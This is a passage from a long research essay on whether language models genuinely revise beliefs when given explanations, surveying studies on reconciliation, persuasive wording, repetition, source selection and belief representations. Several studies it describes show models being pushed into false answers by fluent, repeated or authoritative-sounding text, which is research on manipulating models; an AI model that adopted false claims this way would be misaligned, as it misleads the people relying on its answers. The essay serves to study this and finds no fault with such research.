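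A person who sincerely switches to "IT and medicine" has therefore probably changed their mind, because there were so many easier ways to respond. The same inference is weaker for a model, which can produce the passage's answer without weighing the data against anything. Chinn and Brewer don't list this possibility because they were describing people who were trying to work out what was true.

### Explaining an inconsistency before resolving it

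*Human-Aware Belief Revision* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) draws on work by Philip Johnson-Laird, Sangeet Khemlani and others, who found that people faced with an inconsistency first look for an explanation of how it arose, then let that explanation guide which beliefs they give up. As a result, people often change their beliefs more than consistency requires, while many formal theories hold that a reasoner should change as little as possible.

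Vasileiou and Yeoh tested this with short puzzles. In one, worried people find it difficult to concentrate, and Alice was worried, but she did not find it difficult to concentrate. The smallest repair, by their definition, is to decide that Alice wasn't worried. The alternative is to qualify the general rule, perhaps because people with good coping strategies can concentrate despite their worries.

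They asked 62 people to explain nine such puzzles each. Of the 499 explanations they could classify, 83 percent changed the rule and 17 percent denied the particular fact. In a second experiment, another 60 people received ready-made explanations, chosen from the most plausible in the first experiment, and reported which statements they would keep, discard or alter. Of the 313 classifiable responses, 92 percent went beyond the minimal repair, with an average of nearly two changes per response.

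To measure the size of a revision, Vasileiou and Yeoh compare everything that follows from a person's beliefs before and after it. If Γ(B) is the set of particular facts that follow from the old beliefs B, and Γ(B′) the set that follows from the new beliefs B′, then

D(B, B′) = |Γ(B) △ Γ(B′)| / |Γ(B) ∪ Γ(B′)|.

The numerator is the number of facts in one set but not the other, and the denominator is the number of facts in at least one of the sets. Suppose Alice believes that worried people have insomnia, and that Charlie and Diana are worried. She then learns that Charlie sleeps well because he has a coping strategy. If she makes an exception for Charlie alone, three of the six facts differ and D is 0.5. If she drops the rule altogether, she also loses her reason to think that Diana has insomnia, and D rises to about 0.67. The larger revision isn't obviously better, because she has learned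 nothing new about Diana.

These results come closest to directly supporting the view, since they show people using explanations to reorganise related beliefs. But they don't show that an explanation makes people accept a claim they would otherwise reject. The puzzles presented the contradicting statement as a fact, so participants didn't have to decide whether to believe it. In the second experiment, Vasileiou and Yeoh also told participants that the explanation came from a trustworthy source, and they had no comparison group that received no explanation. All the explanations they supplied were reasons why a general rule might fail, so it would have been strange if most people had denied the particular fact instead.

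Vasileiou and Yeoh's definition of an explanation is also stricter than the standard the rationales had to meet. The statements in an explanation must be consistent with each other, together imply the fact to be explained, and include nothing unnecessary. The Kodimunai rationale ends by placing "a considerable portion" of residents in modern sectors and calls their occupations "prevalent". The question was about the most common occupations, and neither phrase implies that these are the most common.

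### Making both statements true

A person can try to resolve a contradiction by looking for a way both statements could be true, or by arguing that one is false. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, call the first reconciling and the second arbitrating. In their example, Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day. Both statements can be true if it is her job to fetch coffee for her colleagues.

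The Kodimunai rationale reconciles older and newer texts about the village by explaining how each could be right about a different period. It does not reconcile the two answers, because the question is about the most common occupation now and GPT-4o had to argue for the professions. A full reconciliation might have been that many residents work in various professions, but none of these employs as many people as fishing. A model that understood and accepted that explanation would keep its prior answer.

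This creates a problem for the experiment as evidence of revision. Sun and colleagues measured a rationale's influence by how far it moved models towards the counter-prior answer. By that measure, an explanation that better reconciled the two claims might appear less effective.

Models may also be unable to write good reconciliations on demand. Chan and colleagues gave 13 models 195 pairs of apparently contradictory sentences and asked them to write one sentence reconciling each pair. The pairs came from a collection in which 100 people had judged each pair and had never unanimously called one contradictory. An explanation succeeded if it didn't contradict the first statement and, together with that statement, made the second most likely true. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, applied these criteria.

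Success rates ranged from 11 percent for the smallest model, answering immediately, to 63 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol when it could reason first. Most models could fairly easily avoid contradicting the first statement but had more trouble writing something that made the second follow. In one pair, a group cooked all its food in a single large clay pot but used multiple clay pots. GPT-5.6 Sol reconciled the two statements by writing that the pot wore out and the group replaced it several times. Qwen3.5-9B, without reasoning, replied that the group had probably shared the single pot, which doesn't explain why the group used multiple pots.

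All 13 models did better when they could reason before answering, though some gained very little. Among the answers that involved reasoning, longer ones tended to be worse. Doubling the length was associated with 44 percent lower odds of success, even after Chan and colleagues controlled for differences between models and for how many people had called the pair contradictory. They suggest that models may be overthinking. Some pairs may also be harder for models in ways the human judgments don't capture, and that difficulty would then cause both the long reasoning and the failure.

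The success rates may be somewhat too high. Two of the researchers checked 104 explanations, and their agreement with the judge was only moderate, though not much lower than their agreement with each other. Among the 79 explanations on which the two agreed, they accepted only 57 percent of those the judge passed. The judge was better at spotting explanations that were deliberately useless but relevant in wording, and approved no more than 6 percent of them.

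GPT-4o, which wrote the rationales in the central experiment, was not one of the 13 models and is older than all of them. One check on its rationales used a model to judge whether they explained the conflict. Newer models fail at least a third of the time on single sentences, so this check is a weak guarantee that the rationales did explain it. Also, Chan and colleagues tested only how well models write reconciliations, which is a different skill from responding well to them.

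### Whether models and people find the same arguments convincing

Even if explanations reliably changed people's beliefs, they might not change a model's, because people and models learn in very different ways. The similarity needs its own evidence, and the most direct comparison so far is discouraging.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster marks it with a delta symbol. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. They then told eight models to play the poster and judge whether each reply had changed the poster's view.

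The models agreed with the posters only slightly more than chance, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. They were wrong on 41 to 46 percent of the replies, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted far too many arguments and GLM-4.7 rejected far too many, but the models still agreed with each other considerably more than any of them agreed with the posters.

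A defender of the view could reply that the models were playing a role, so the study didn't measure changes in their own beliefs. The role clearly affected the predictions, since all eight models predicted fewer changes of mind when Chen and colleagues told them to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers. The defender could also object that a delta is a noisy label. It records one person's reaction to one reply, and a poster who changed their mind after further discussion counts as unpersuaded by the reply that started it. Finally, Chen and colleagues did not ask other people to make the same predictions. Strangers might also do poorly at guessing what would persuade a particular poster, so without that comparison it is hard to judge how bad a kappa of 0.178 is.

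These are fair points, but they don't refute the result. Noise in the labels could hide a similarity between people and models, but it shouldn't reverse a pattern. People were more likely to award a delta to a reply that added new material, while models were more likely to accept one that stayed close to the wording of the original post. Agreement was about equally low for claims of value, policy and fact, so the result is still relevant to Kodimunai, which is a matter of fact, even though most of the posts concerned values or policies.

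The best defence of the view is that it requires models to respond to the reasons in an explanation, not to favour the same arguments as people. Two people can both be open to reasons and still disagree about which arguments are good. Chen and colleagues did find some common ground between models and people. Replies with links to outside sources did better with both, as one might expect if both were looking for evidence. But the feature that most strongly predicted success with people, and that also worked on models, was the length of the reply, and a longer reply may contain more words without containing more reasons.

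## The view that explanations only add persuasive weight

The Kodimunai rationale may persuade models through its reasons, or only because it adds more words in support of the same answer. Four of its five sentences state in some form that residents have moved into professional work, and the last begins "This is a clear indication". A model could pick up the answer from this repetition and emphasis without weighing what the text says about schools or nearby cities.

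If rationales generally work like this, they add only persuasive weight. Their effect would come from their length, fluency and confident tone, so a bad reason written in the same style would work as well as a good one. This would explain why repeating the original passage raised context-task scores about as much as explaining it did.

The repetition result alone is weak evidence for the view, because two different causes can produce gains of similar size. Other researchers have varied the arguments, the wording and the amount of repetition separately. Two of their experiments included Qwen2.5-7B, which Sun and colleagues also tested.

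### Arguments for and against the same answer

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 commonsense questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge, and picked the right answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o, which also wrote the Kodimunai rationale, wrote short rationales for and against each of the 200 answers. Seventeen models then rated how plausible each answer was on a five-point scale, with no rationale, only the one for, only the one against, or both. Five people also rated each answer in each condition.

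The table shows how far the average rating moved from the rating without a rationale. The first number in each cell is for the social questions, and the second is for the general knowledge questions.

| Rationale | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a wrong answer | +0.47, +0.45 | +0.88, +1.03 | +0.82, +0.92 |
| For a right answer | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.26, +0.25 | +0.42, +0.31 |
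| Against a right answer | −1.39, −1.08 | −1.70, −1.74 | −1.09, −1.21 |
| Against a wrong answer | −0.49, −0.45 | −0.74, −0.76 | −0.45, −0.47 |
| Both, for a right answer | −0.75, −0.65 | −0.60, −0.54 | −0.32, −0.36 |
| Both, for a wrong answer | +0.05, −0.17 | +0.16, +0.25 | +0.22, +0.30 |

The models moved towards whichever side's rationale they read, although Palta and colleagues point out that the rationales contain no new evidence. In one question, about where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, the right answer is the bedroom. The rationale for this answer mentions that bedrooms are private and quiet, while the one against it mentions that many people share their homes. Neither adds a fact about this person, and both points were surely in the models' training data.

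GPT-4o can write a passable case for either side on request, so such a case is almost no evidence of which side is right. It could as easily have explained why fishing still dominates the village of Kodimunai. A model swayed by explanations for either side would probably have accepted that one too, in which case its switch to "IT and medicine" depended on which answer the researchers had asked GPT-4o to defend.

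Reading both opposing arguments, neither of them informative, didn't restore the models' original judgment. For OpenAI's models on the social questions, the gap between right and wrong answers shrank from about 1.7 points to 1.0.

People changed their ratings less than the models did after reading arguments for wrong answers, and they lowered their ratings of right answers after reading arguments for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone works hard to show that an obvious answer is plausible, readers start to suspect that it is only plausible. The models showed no sign of this. This is another problem for the idea that explanations affect models as they affect people, because the human readers seem to have considered why someone was making the argument.

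Someone who thinks explanations work by giving reasons can still account for much of this. An argument may remind a reader of something it knew but had overlooked, as a chess commentator can change a viewer's opinion of a position that hasn't changed. Nobody graded the rationales for quality, so the better ones may have moved the models further. The number of words in a rationale also barely predicted how far ratings moved, for models or for people, which counts against the simplest version of the persuasive-weight view.

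### Changing the wording but not the claim

A more direct test keeps the claim fixed, gives no argument, and changes only how a speaker words it. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) built such a benchmark, EoBench, in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. They took 3,462 facts, such as the capital of France, chose a false alternative for each, and used templates to word the false claim in 19 ways. Each model was shown one version and then asked two yes-or-no questions, whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is. It counted as following the claim only if it answered yes for London and no for Paris. They tested 18 models with 1 to 30 billion weights and excluded two from the analysis because those two got too few of the facts right to begin with.

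Averaged over the other 16, six wordings ranked more persuasive than chance would predict: talking to the model as if to a child ("Okay sweetie"), commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions, and emotional appeals. Four ranked less persuasive: counterfactuals, reports of what someone else believes, hedged statements, and questions.

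Some of these differences are desirable. A speaker who says that London "might be" the capital has committed to less than one who says that it is, "my brother believes" is poor evidence about France, and "Suppose London is the capital" is a request to go along with the claim. The differences produced by commands and baby talk are harder to defend, because those wordings offer no more support than a plain assertion. They are the best evidence in EoBench that wording alone can persuade. However, Du and colleagues tested how the wordings ranked, and a consistent difference in rank can come from a small difference in effect.

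Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the false claims less often than smaller ones. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, which were further trained to follow users' requests, followed them at a high rate at every size. In most pairs of tuned and untuned models, instruction tuning made the model less likely to follow the claim, but the tuned version of Qwen3-8B followed it 18 percentage points more often than the untuned one. Du and colleagues explain the general trend by saying that instruction tuning rewards attention to the prompt, but that would seem to make tuned models more likely to follow the claim.

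Size may also protect a model less than these results suggest. In several of the families, larger models resisted more on average, but their resistance depended more on the wording. GPT-5.2, which is far more capable than any model in EoBench, usually failed to give its own answer on the memory task after reading a plausible contradiction, so a model that rejects a single false sentence can still accept a believable paragraph.

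An older study suggested that relevance is the surface feature that matters most. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave models one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded how often the models' answers agreed with each paragraph. Then they had another model edit the paragraphs. Compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end, adding scientific references, adding information or making the tone more objective either had no effect on a paragraph's success rate or lowered it. Stating at the top which question the text was about raised the rate substantially.

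The models were LLaMA-2, GPT-4 and others of that period, and the prompt told them to use only the texts, so the result describes those models better than current systems. Other evidence also supports it only partly. Appeals to authority were among the more persuasive wordings in EoBench, though there a single sentence competed with the model's memory rather than with another text. But the finding about relevance fits the Kodimunai rationale well. The rationale's closing phrase, "prevalent in the community", is much closer to a question about the most common occupation than anything in the original sentence, and some of the rationale's influence could come from that phrase alone. Wan and colleagues also found that extra information didn't help, which is another reason to doubt that the amount of information explains much by itself.

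### Repetition as a source of apparent truth

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and usually attribute it to fluency, meaning that a familiar statement is easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, tested for the effect in 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3, using obscure claims such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". Earlier exposure raised truth ratings in both groups, but not ratings of how interesting, important or cheerful the statements were.

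In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested newer models with the same 100 statements. Each model played a social media user scrolling through five feeds of four posts, and one statement appeared in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7, with the feeds still in its prompt.

| Model | Change in truth rating | Change in importance rating |
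|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

The result for Qwen2.5-7B matters most here because it is one of the models in the central experiment. Repetition raised its truth ratings by a full point on a seven-point scale, which is a large change for statements that came with no support. But the model also rated the repeated statements as more important, by an even larger margin, and as more interesting and more cheerful. Bouleimen and colleagues therefore attribute its result to mere exposure, a general preference for the familiar, and think that only Gemma shows a clear effect specific to truth. Repetition seems to raise Qwen's ratings of any kind, which is even further from weighing evidence than an effect on truth ratings alone would be.

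The experiment is limited as evidence about Kodimunai for two reasons. It compares statements that appeared five times with statements that never appeared, so a single appearance might have produced much of the change. A model is also unlikely to have a firm view on these statements, whereas Sun and colleagues selected questions that a model had answered consistently.

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, come closer on the second point because they used false versions of well-known facts. They told a model to argue for the false version using one of eleven strategies, then gave the argument to another copy of the model and checked whether it adopted the claim. With Qwen2.5-7B, repetition succeeded 55 percent of the time and a strategy based on fluency 53 percent. The "argument quality" strategy succeeded 41 percent of the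 time, slightly less than the 44 percent with no strategy.

Repetition succeeded 26 percent of the time with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 29 percent for no strategy and 41 percent for fluency. Fluency was also the most effective strategy with GPT-4o in all four subject areas that Ju and colleagues compared, though its lead was tiny in one. Repetition therefore worked on Qwen2.5-7B and did little to Llama-3.1-8B in two quite different experiments. Susceptibility to repetition seems to depend on the model, and an average over several models will hide this.

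The poor result for "argument quality" is weak evidence that the model ignores reasons. In one case the model had to argue that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris, when he worked in Munich. There are no good arguments for that, so the model couldn't supply the quality the researchers asked for. A model that responds to reasons should have resisted those arguments, and Qwen2.5-7B did resist them a little more than average. But it accepted the same false claim much more often when the claim came with repetition or smooth prose, which is still troubling.

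### Whether the reasons matter at all

None of this shows that models ignore what an explanation says. A model may respond to both the manner and the content of an explanation, as a juror may respond to both a barrister's confidence and the fingerprint evidence. To show that only manner matters, an experiment has to change the content while keeping the manner the same, and find that this has no effect on the model's beliefs.

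The central experiment offers slight evidence that the content of an explanation matters. Rationales moved models further from their own answers than repetition did on the memory task, but repetition had the larger effect when models saw two opposing passages. If both worked only by adding weight to an answer, the same one should have had the larger effect in both cases.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), comes closest to the experiment needed to answer the question. They showed 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They kept the answer the same and varied the explanation. Some explanations gave ordinary reasons for the answer, and others used one of 41 persuasion techniques. The controls were text that looked like an explanation but mentioned nothing specific,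 and explanations borrowed from a different item on a similar subject.

With no explanation, the models rejected 42.4 percent of the wrong answers and 23.3 percent of the right ones. With an ordinary justification, the figures fell to 29.7 and 12.6 percent. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate two possible causes, a loss of the ability to tell right from wrong and a greater willingness to say yes. If W is the share of wrong answers a model rejects, R the share of right answers it rejects, and z the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then

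d′ = z(W) − z(R) and c = ½[z(W) + z(R)].

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means that the model accepts answers more readily. The average rates give a d′ of about 0.54 without an explanation and 0.61 with one, while c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues did the calculation separately for each model and found the same pattern. On average, explanations clearly shifted the models towards acceptance but did not clearly change their discrimination.

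So far this favours the persuasive-weight view, but the controls do not. Empty explanations made the models slightly more likely to reject an answer, and borrowed ones made them much more likely to reject it. So text that looks like an explanation helps only if it supports the particular answer. Forceful rhetoric did not help either. Three models rated how rhetorical each technique was, and the ratings did not correlate with how many wrong answers the technique got accepted. Threats and dense factual detail were at opposite ends of the rhetoric scale but worked about equally well.

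*From Evidence to Belief*, a 2025 paper on how models' confidence responds to evidence, also found that irrelevant evidence lowered confidence on most measures. This agrees with the controls, but models may simply lose confidence when a prompt confuses them.

Two of the newer models in the image study behaved differently from the rest. The content of the explanations barely affected Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Luna judged answers better when given an ordinary justification, rejecting more of the wrong answers (38.5 percent, up from 28.1) and fewer of the right ones (16.7 percent, down from 22.6). This would be expected of a model that checks an explanation against the image and uses information from both. But Luna showed the same weakness as the other models on a separate set of questions, so the improvement may not be general.

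Explanations borrowed from other questions are an imperfect test of irrelevant reasons because they may point to a different answer. A model that rejects the proposed answer could then be responding to a contradiction rather than to irrelevance. The study also included no circular explanations, which mention the right subject but only repeat the claim without supporting it.

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, tested circular arguments and nine other kinds of fallacy. They kept only the cases in which a model knew the correct answer and had not accepted a false claim when it was stated without an argument. The model then read up to three fallacious arguments for that claim. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B resisted the circular arguments 58 percent of the time, the much larger Llama-3.1-405B 89 percent, and DeepSeek-V3 97 percent. Red herrings, which change the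 subject, gave similar figures (61, 90 and 97 percent). Arguments that slide between two meanings of a word were far more effective against the Llama models, and even the largest resisted them only 19 percent of the time.

The design doesn't quite support the conclusion that empty reasons persuade small models but mostly fail to persuade large ones. Shen and colleagues gave the writers of the arguments invented facts to use, so an argument they labelled circular could also contain false evidence, and a model might reasonably respond to that evidence. Without sound arguments for comparison, the study also can't show whether the 58 percent reflects susceptibility to bad reasoning or to argument in general.

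### A fair test of the two views

The evidence rules out the simplest version of the view, in which any fluent, confident paragraph would persuade a model. It doesn't rule out a milder version, in which models check whether a text supports an answer but do little to check whether the support is good. That would explain why empty reasons fail to persuade, why ordinary reasons make both right and wrong answers more persuasive, and why GPT-4o can shift other models' answers in either direction.

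A test on Kodimunai would add sound, irrelevant or circular reasons to the original sentence. The added paragraphs would have to match in length and in how often they state the answer, because Qwen2.5-7B responds strongly to repetition. It would also help to write the sound version in several styles, since sound reasons are usually well written. The three accounts differ on how far each paragraph should move a model towards the professions.

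| Added paragraph | Only style and quantity count | Any apparent support counts | Good reasons count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasons, fluent | Far | Far | Far |
| Sound reasons, clumsy prose | Less far | Far | Far |
| False or feeble reasons about Kodimunai, fluent | Far | Far | Little |
| Circular reasons, fluent | Far | Uncertain | Little |
| Reasons about another village, fluent | Far | Little | Little |

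The third row best distinguishes the milder version from a real response to reasons, but it is the hardest to build. A model can recognise a weak reason from the text alone, but recognising a false one requires background knowledge. If the paragraph attributes the change to a university that Kodimunai doesn't have, a model with no knowledge of the village has no basis for rejecting that reason, and following the paragraph wouldn't indicate poor reasoning. The test would therefore need questions for which the model has learned both the background facts and the disputed answer. It would also need cases in which the counter-prior answer is true, because otherwise a model that resisted every paragraph would appear to evaluate reasons carefully.

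## The view that the model is choosing a source, not changing its mind

The view that explanations work through their reasons and the view that they work through fluent prose both treat a model's answer about Kodimunai as evidence of what the model now believes. A third view rejects that assumption. If an exercise says that London is the capital of France and then asks for the capital, a pupil will probably write "London" while still believing that it is Paris. The pupil has two answers available and gives the one that the exercise calls for. A model that answers "IT and medicine" after reading about the village may be doing the same.

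If so, the context task can't provide evidence of revision, because a model could have scored 100 while rejecting everything in the passage. The gains Sun and colleagues found on this task may mean only that rationales made the passage's answer easier to find.

### Why the memory task is harder to explain away

On the memory task, reporting what the passage says is a mistake, and rationales made this mistake much more common. Defenders of the third view need to explain that increase by something other than obedience.

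One possible explanation is that models are bad at ignoring text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that adding a passage made six models drop answers they knew in over 60 percent of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. This can't fully explain the central experiment, because models were much better at ignoring absurd passages than plausible ones.

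The prompt may also have left unclear which source the user wanted the model to use. Read literally, the instruction to "ignore everything given to you" includes the question and the four options. The passage then followed under the label "Context", which usually introduces text the user wants the model to use. A paragraph explaining the village's economy looks even more like material for an answer than a single sentence does. Firmer wording didn't help Mistral-7B, but the firmer wording gave no reason why a user would supply a passage and then want it ignored.

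### Three situations that earlier studies mixed together

A clearer instruction should help if uncertainty about the source is part of the problem. The best evidence on this comes from *Three Regimes* (May 2026), whose only author is Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher. He sorts conflict experiments into three "regimes":

- The model sees a contradicting text, and nothing draws attention to its own answer. The quality of the text matters most.
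- The model's own answer and the contradicting text are both in play. What matters most is how well the model knows the fact.
- The task specifies which source to use, and this outweighs everything else.

Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions from PopQA and divided them into three equal groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. For each question he wrote one sentence asserting a wrong answer, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (it was Gus Trikonis). He then made 9,970 calls to five models. Some calls contained only the question, some put the sentence before it, and in some the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. For 100 of the questions, he also told the models to use only the document or to use their own knowledge. None of the calls included a rationale.

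The table shows how often each model gave the wrong answer from the sentence, in percent.

| Model | Sentence and question only | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 63 |

The last column counts all 100 questions. The paper's headline rates are higher, from 6 percent for GPT-5.5 to 71 percent for DeepSeek V3, because they exclude replies that matched neither answer, such as refusals. The published figures imply 34 such replies from Claude and 49 from Gemini, so these models often avoided the answer given in the sentence without clearly returning to their own.

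Even so, the results for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini strongly support the third view. These models almost always gave the sentence's answer by default, but almost never did when asked for their own knowledge. If the sentence had changed their beliefs, it should have changed their answers in both cases.

GPT-5.2 did far worse on Sun and colleagues' memory task, but GPT-5.5 is a newer model and only had to resist a bare assertion. Jeripity Venkata's instruction was also clearer, because it warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The difference in results fits the idea that uncertainty about the source caused some of the errors in the central experiment. But a warning about errors is also a reason to distrust the assertion, so a model weighing evidence would also have moved back towards its own answer.

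Obedience doesn't fully explain these results. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched answers on 95 percent of questions about little-viewed subjects but only 71 percent of those about popular ones. (The paper's discussion mistakenly gives the 95 percent figure for well-known facts.) A model that simply deferred to the latest text would have switched equally often on both.

The comparison between the first two regimes is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop in the second column to the structure of the conversation, but his prompt there also included the words "New source disagrees", which could have made the models less likely to accept the new source. He also kept questions that a model couldn't answer, such as who directed a film, and on those it had no belief to revise. Without any document, the models were right only 40 to 62 percent of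 the time.

Jeripity Venkata uses the three regimes to explain why earlier studies disagreed. He places the difference between Longpre and colleagues' results and those of Xie and colleagues within the first regime and attributes it to the coherence of the texts. He assigns the confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues found to the second regime, and the opposite demands of Sun and colleagues' tasks to the third. In a 2022 study by Hung-Ting Chen, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi, models that read 50 to 100 passages answered from memory less than 4 percent of the time. Jeripity Venkata argues that so much text overwhelms what the model remembers and returns it to the first regime.

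This is a useful warning against comparing percentages from different setups. But sorting old results is easier than predicting new ones. The claim about coherence also depends on the older studies, because he didn't vary the coherence of his own sentences.

Other researchers have found signs of a choice between sources inside smaller models. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama, Mistral and Gemma models to follow or ignore a false statement on instruction. They reasoned that a model must retrieve both the statement's answer and the one it learned earlier, then choose between them. In a single layer of each model, they found one direction of internal activity that controlled this choice. Changing the activity along that direction could switch the answer, for example from "London" to "Paris" or back. The same direction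 also worked in versions of the models without that training, which suggests that the training did not create it.

### Two answers for two dates

The Kodimunai rationale gives a model another way to adopt the new answer without giving up the old one, because each can be right for its own period. The newer answer is then the right one for a question in the present tense. If the old answer only ever meant "at the time of my training texts", the rationale adds a fact without revising that answer.

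In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) tested whether models take account of which facts can change. From Wikidata, a public database of facts, they collected 2,350 facts that changed in 2025 and 2,381 stable ones. A careful reader should, for example, accept a passage saying that the baseball player Juan Soto has changed teams more readily than one that moves his birth from Santo Domingo to Havana, because a birthplace can't change. They asked the model for what it believed to be true and warned it not to use the passage just because it was there.

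The eight models gave the new, correct answer 52 to 83 percent of the time after reading a true passage about a fact that had changed. They gave the wrong answer 58 to 95 percent of the time after reading a false passage about a fact that had not changed. All but one model adopted the false answers more often than the true ones.

Six of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. They used the possibility of change to settle the conflict in 3 to 36 percent of cases on changed facts, and almost never on stable facts. Wallat and colleagues then told the models to consider whether the answer might change over time. On changed facts, GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the six, then reasoned this way in 60 percent of cases, up from 20 percent, and its correct answers rose from 64 to 75 percent. On stable facts, it still gave the false answer 58 percent of the time. In its reasoning about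 false passages on stable facts, it considered whether the fact could change in 79 percent of cases but used this to decide in only 3.5 percent.

Keeping two answers for two dates can't explain most of these switches, because models also adopted new answers about things that don't change. It could still explain the Kodimunai switch, since occupations do change. Sun and colleagues did not compare rationales about changeable facts with rationales about fixed ones, such as the origin of the grooves on Phobos. A simpler check would be to leave the passage in the prompt and ask what most residents did for a living in 1990 and what they do today. A model that answered "fishing" for 1990 and the professions for today would have kept its old claim under an earlier date. But it would also have revised a belief if it had previously held that fishing was the main occupation now.

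### What would make the new answer a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes looking inside the model for a representation of truth, which is a pattern of activity that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. The paper sets four requirements, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* means the marks are mostly right on facts the model should know. Researchers would first have to check the marks on settled facts, such as Kodimunai's location in Tamil Nadu, because the evidence doesn't settle the village's main occupation. They could then compare how the model marks "most residents fish" before and after it reads the rationale.

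*Coherence* means that the marks are consistent with each other and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. If the rationale leads a model to mark "fishing is the most common occupation" as false, the model should mark "fishing is not the most common occupation" as true. Earlier methods failed this test. Herrmann and Levinstein found that one method's accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent when the test data included sentences with "not".

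*Uniformity* means that the same kind of mark works across subjects, from village occupations to moons and torpedoes. The third view suggests also comparing the marks for claims a model has just read with those for claims it learned in training. If they differ, the model may be keeping track of the passage's contents without treating them as true.

*Use* means the model relies on the marks. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. If researchers change its mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" to false, it should recommend something worse, such as a newspaper. For Kodimunai, researchers could change the mark on the claim about professionals and ask the model whether a shop selling nets or one selling laptops would do better there.

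The switch that Minder and colleagues found affects what a model writes, but it controls which source the model follows, whether or not that source is right. It is therefore not a belief about Kodimunai. Sun and colleagues recorded only answers, so their results can't show whether a rationale changes anything that meets the four requirements.

The requirements don't support the third view either. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model may update its beliefs temporarily from a prompt, so an answer that disappears when the passage is removed could still have been a belief. They also accept that models may have no representation of this kind, in which case "fishing" was never a belief in their sense. Some philosophers would not look at the model's internals at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett held that a system has a belief if attributing that belief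 captures a pattern in its behaviour.

### Accepting a claim without believing it

People also rely on claims they don't believe. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another, and that accepting a claim differs from both believing it and pretending it is true. L. Jonathan Cohen drew a similar distinction that year. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) summarises acceptance as a policy of using a claim as a premise without judging it to be true. Scientists accept Newtonian mechanics in this way when it is a good enough approximation.

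A person who answered "IT and medicine" after reading the passage might therefore be accepting the passage's claims for the sake of the exercise. As with a model, the answer alone wouldn't prove that the person had revised their beliefs.

People also reason from what they accept, which makes acceptance harder to distinguish from belief. A planner who accepts the passage for a transport study will predict more commuters and fewer boats, just as a believer would. Tests of belief depth that ask a model to draw consequences may therefore detect acceptance as well as belief.

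Researchers could better separate them by leaving the passage in place and changing the purpose of the question. They could ask a model to summarise the passage, then to advise a charity on whether to pay for fishing boats in Kodimunai. A model that names the professions in the summary but treats fishing as the main occupation in its advice has accepted the passage for one task only. If it relies on the professions in both, the researchers could tell it that someone invented the passage. A model that believed the claim and had no other evidence for it should then drop it, while one that had accepted it for an exercise could keep using it.

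## Whether a change of answer is a rational response to evidence

Suppose a model drops the answer "fishing" after reading the Kodimunai rationale. If the rationale revised the model's belief, its estimate should have changed because the text gave it evidence, and by no more than that evidence warrants. If the rationale was only persuasive, the size of the change should depend on wording and repetition. If the model was merely reporting the passage, its own estimate may not have changed at all. Measuring how much a model's answer changes, and what causes the change, could help distinguish these cases, but that requires a standard for how much it should change.

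### How far a passage should move a model

The usual standard is Bayes' rule. Let N be the claim that professional work is the most common occupation, F the claim that fishing is, and E a text the model reads. Treating N and F as the only possibilities, the rule in odds form is

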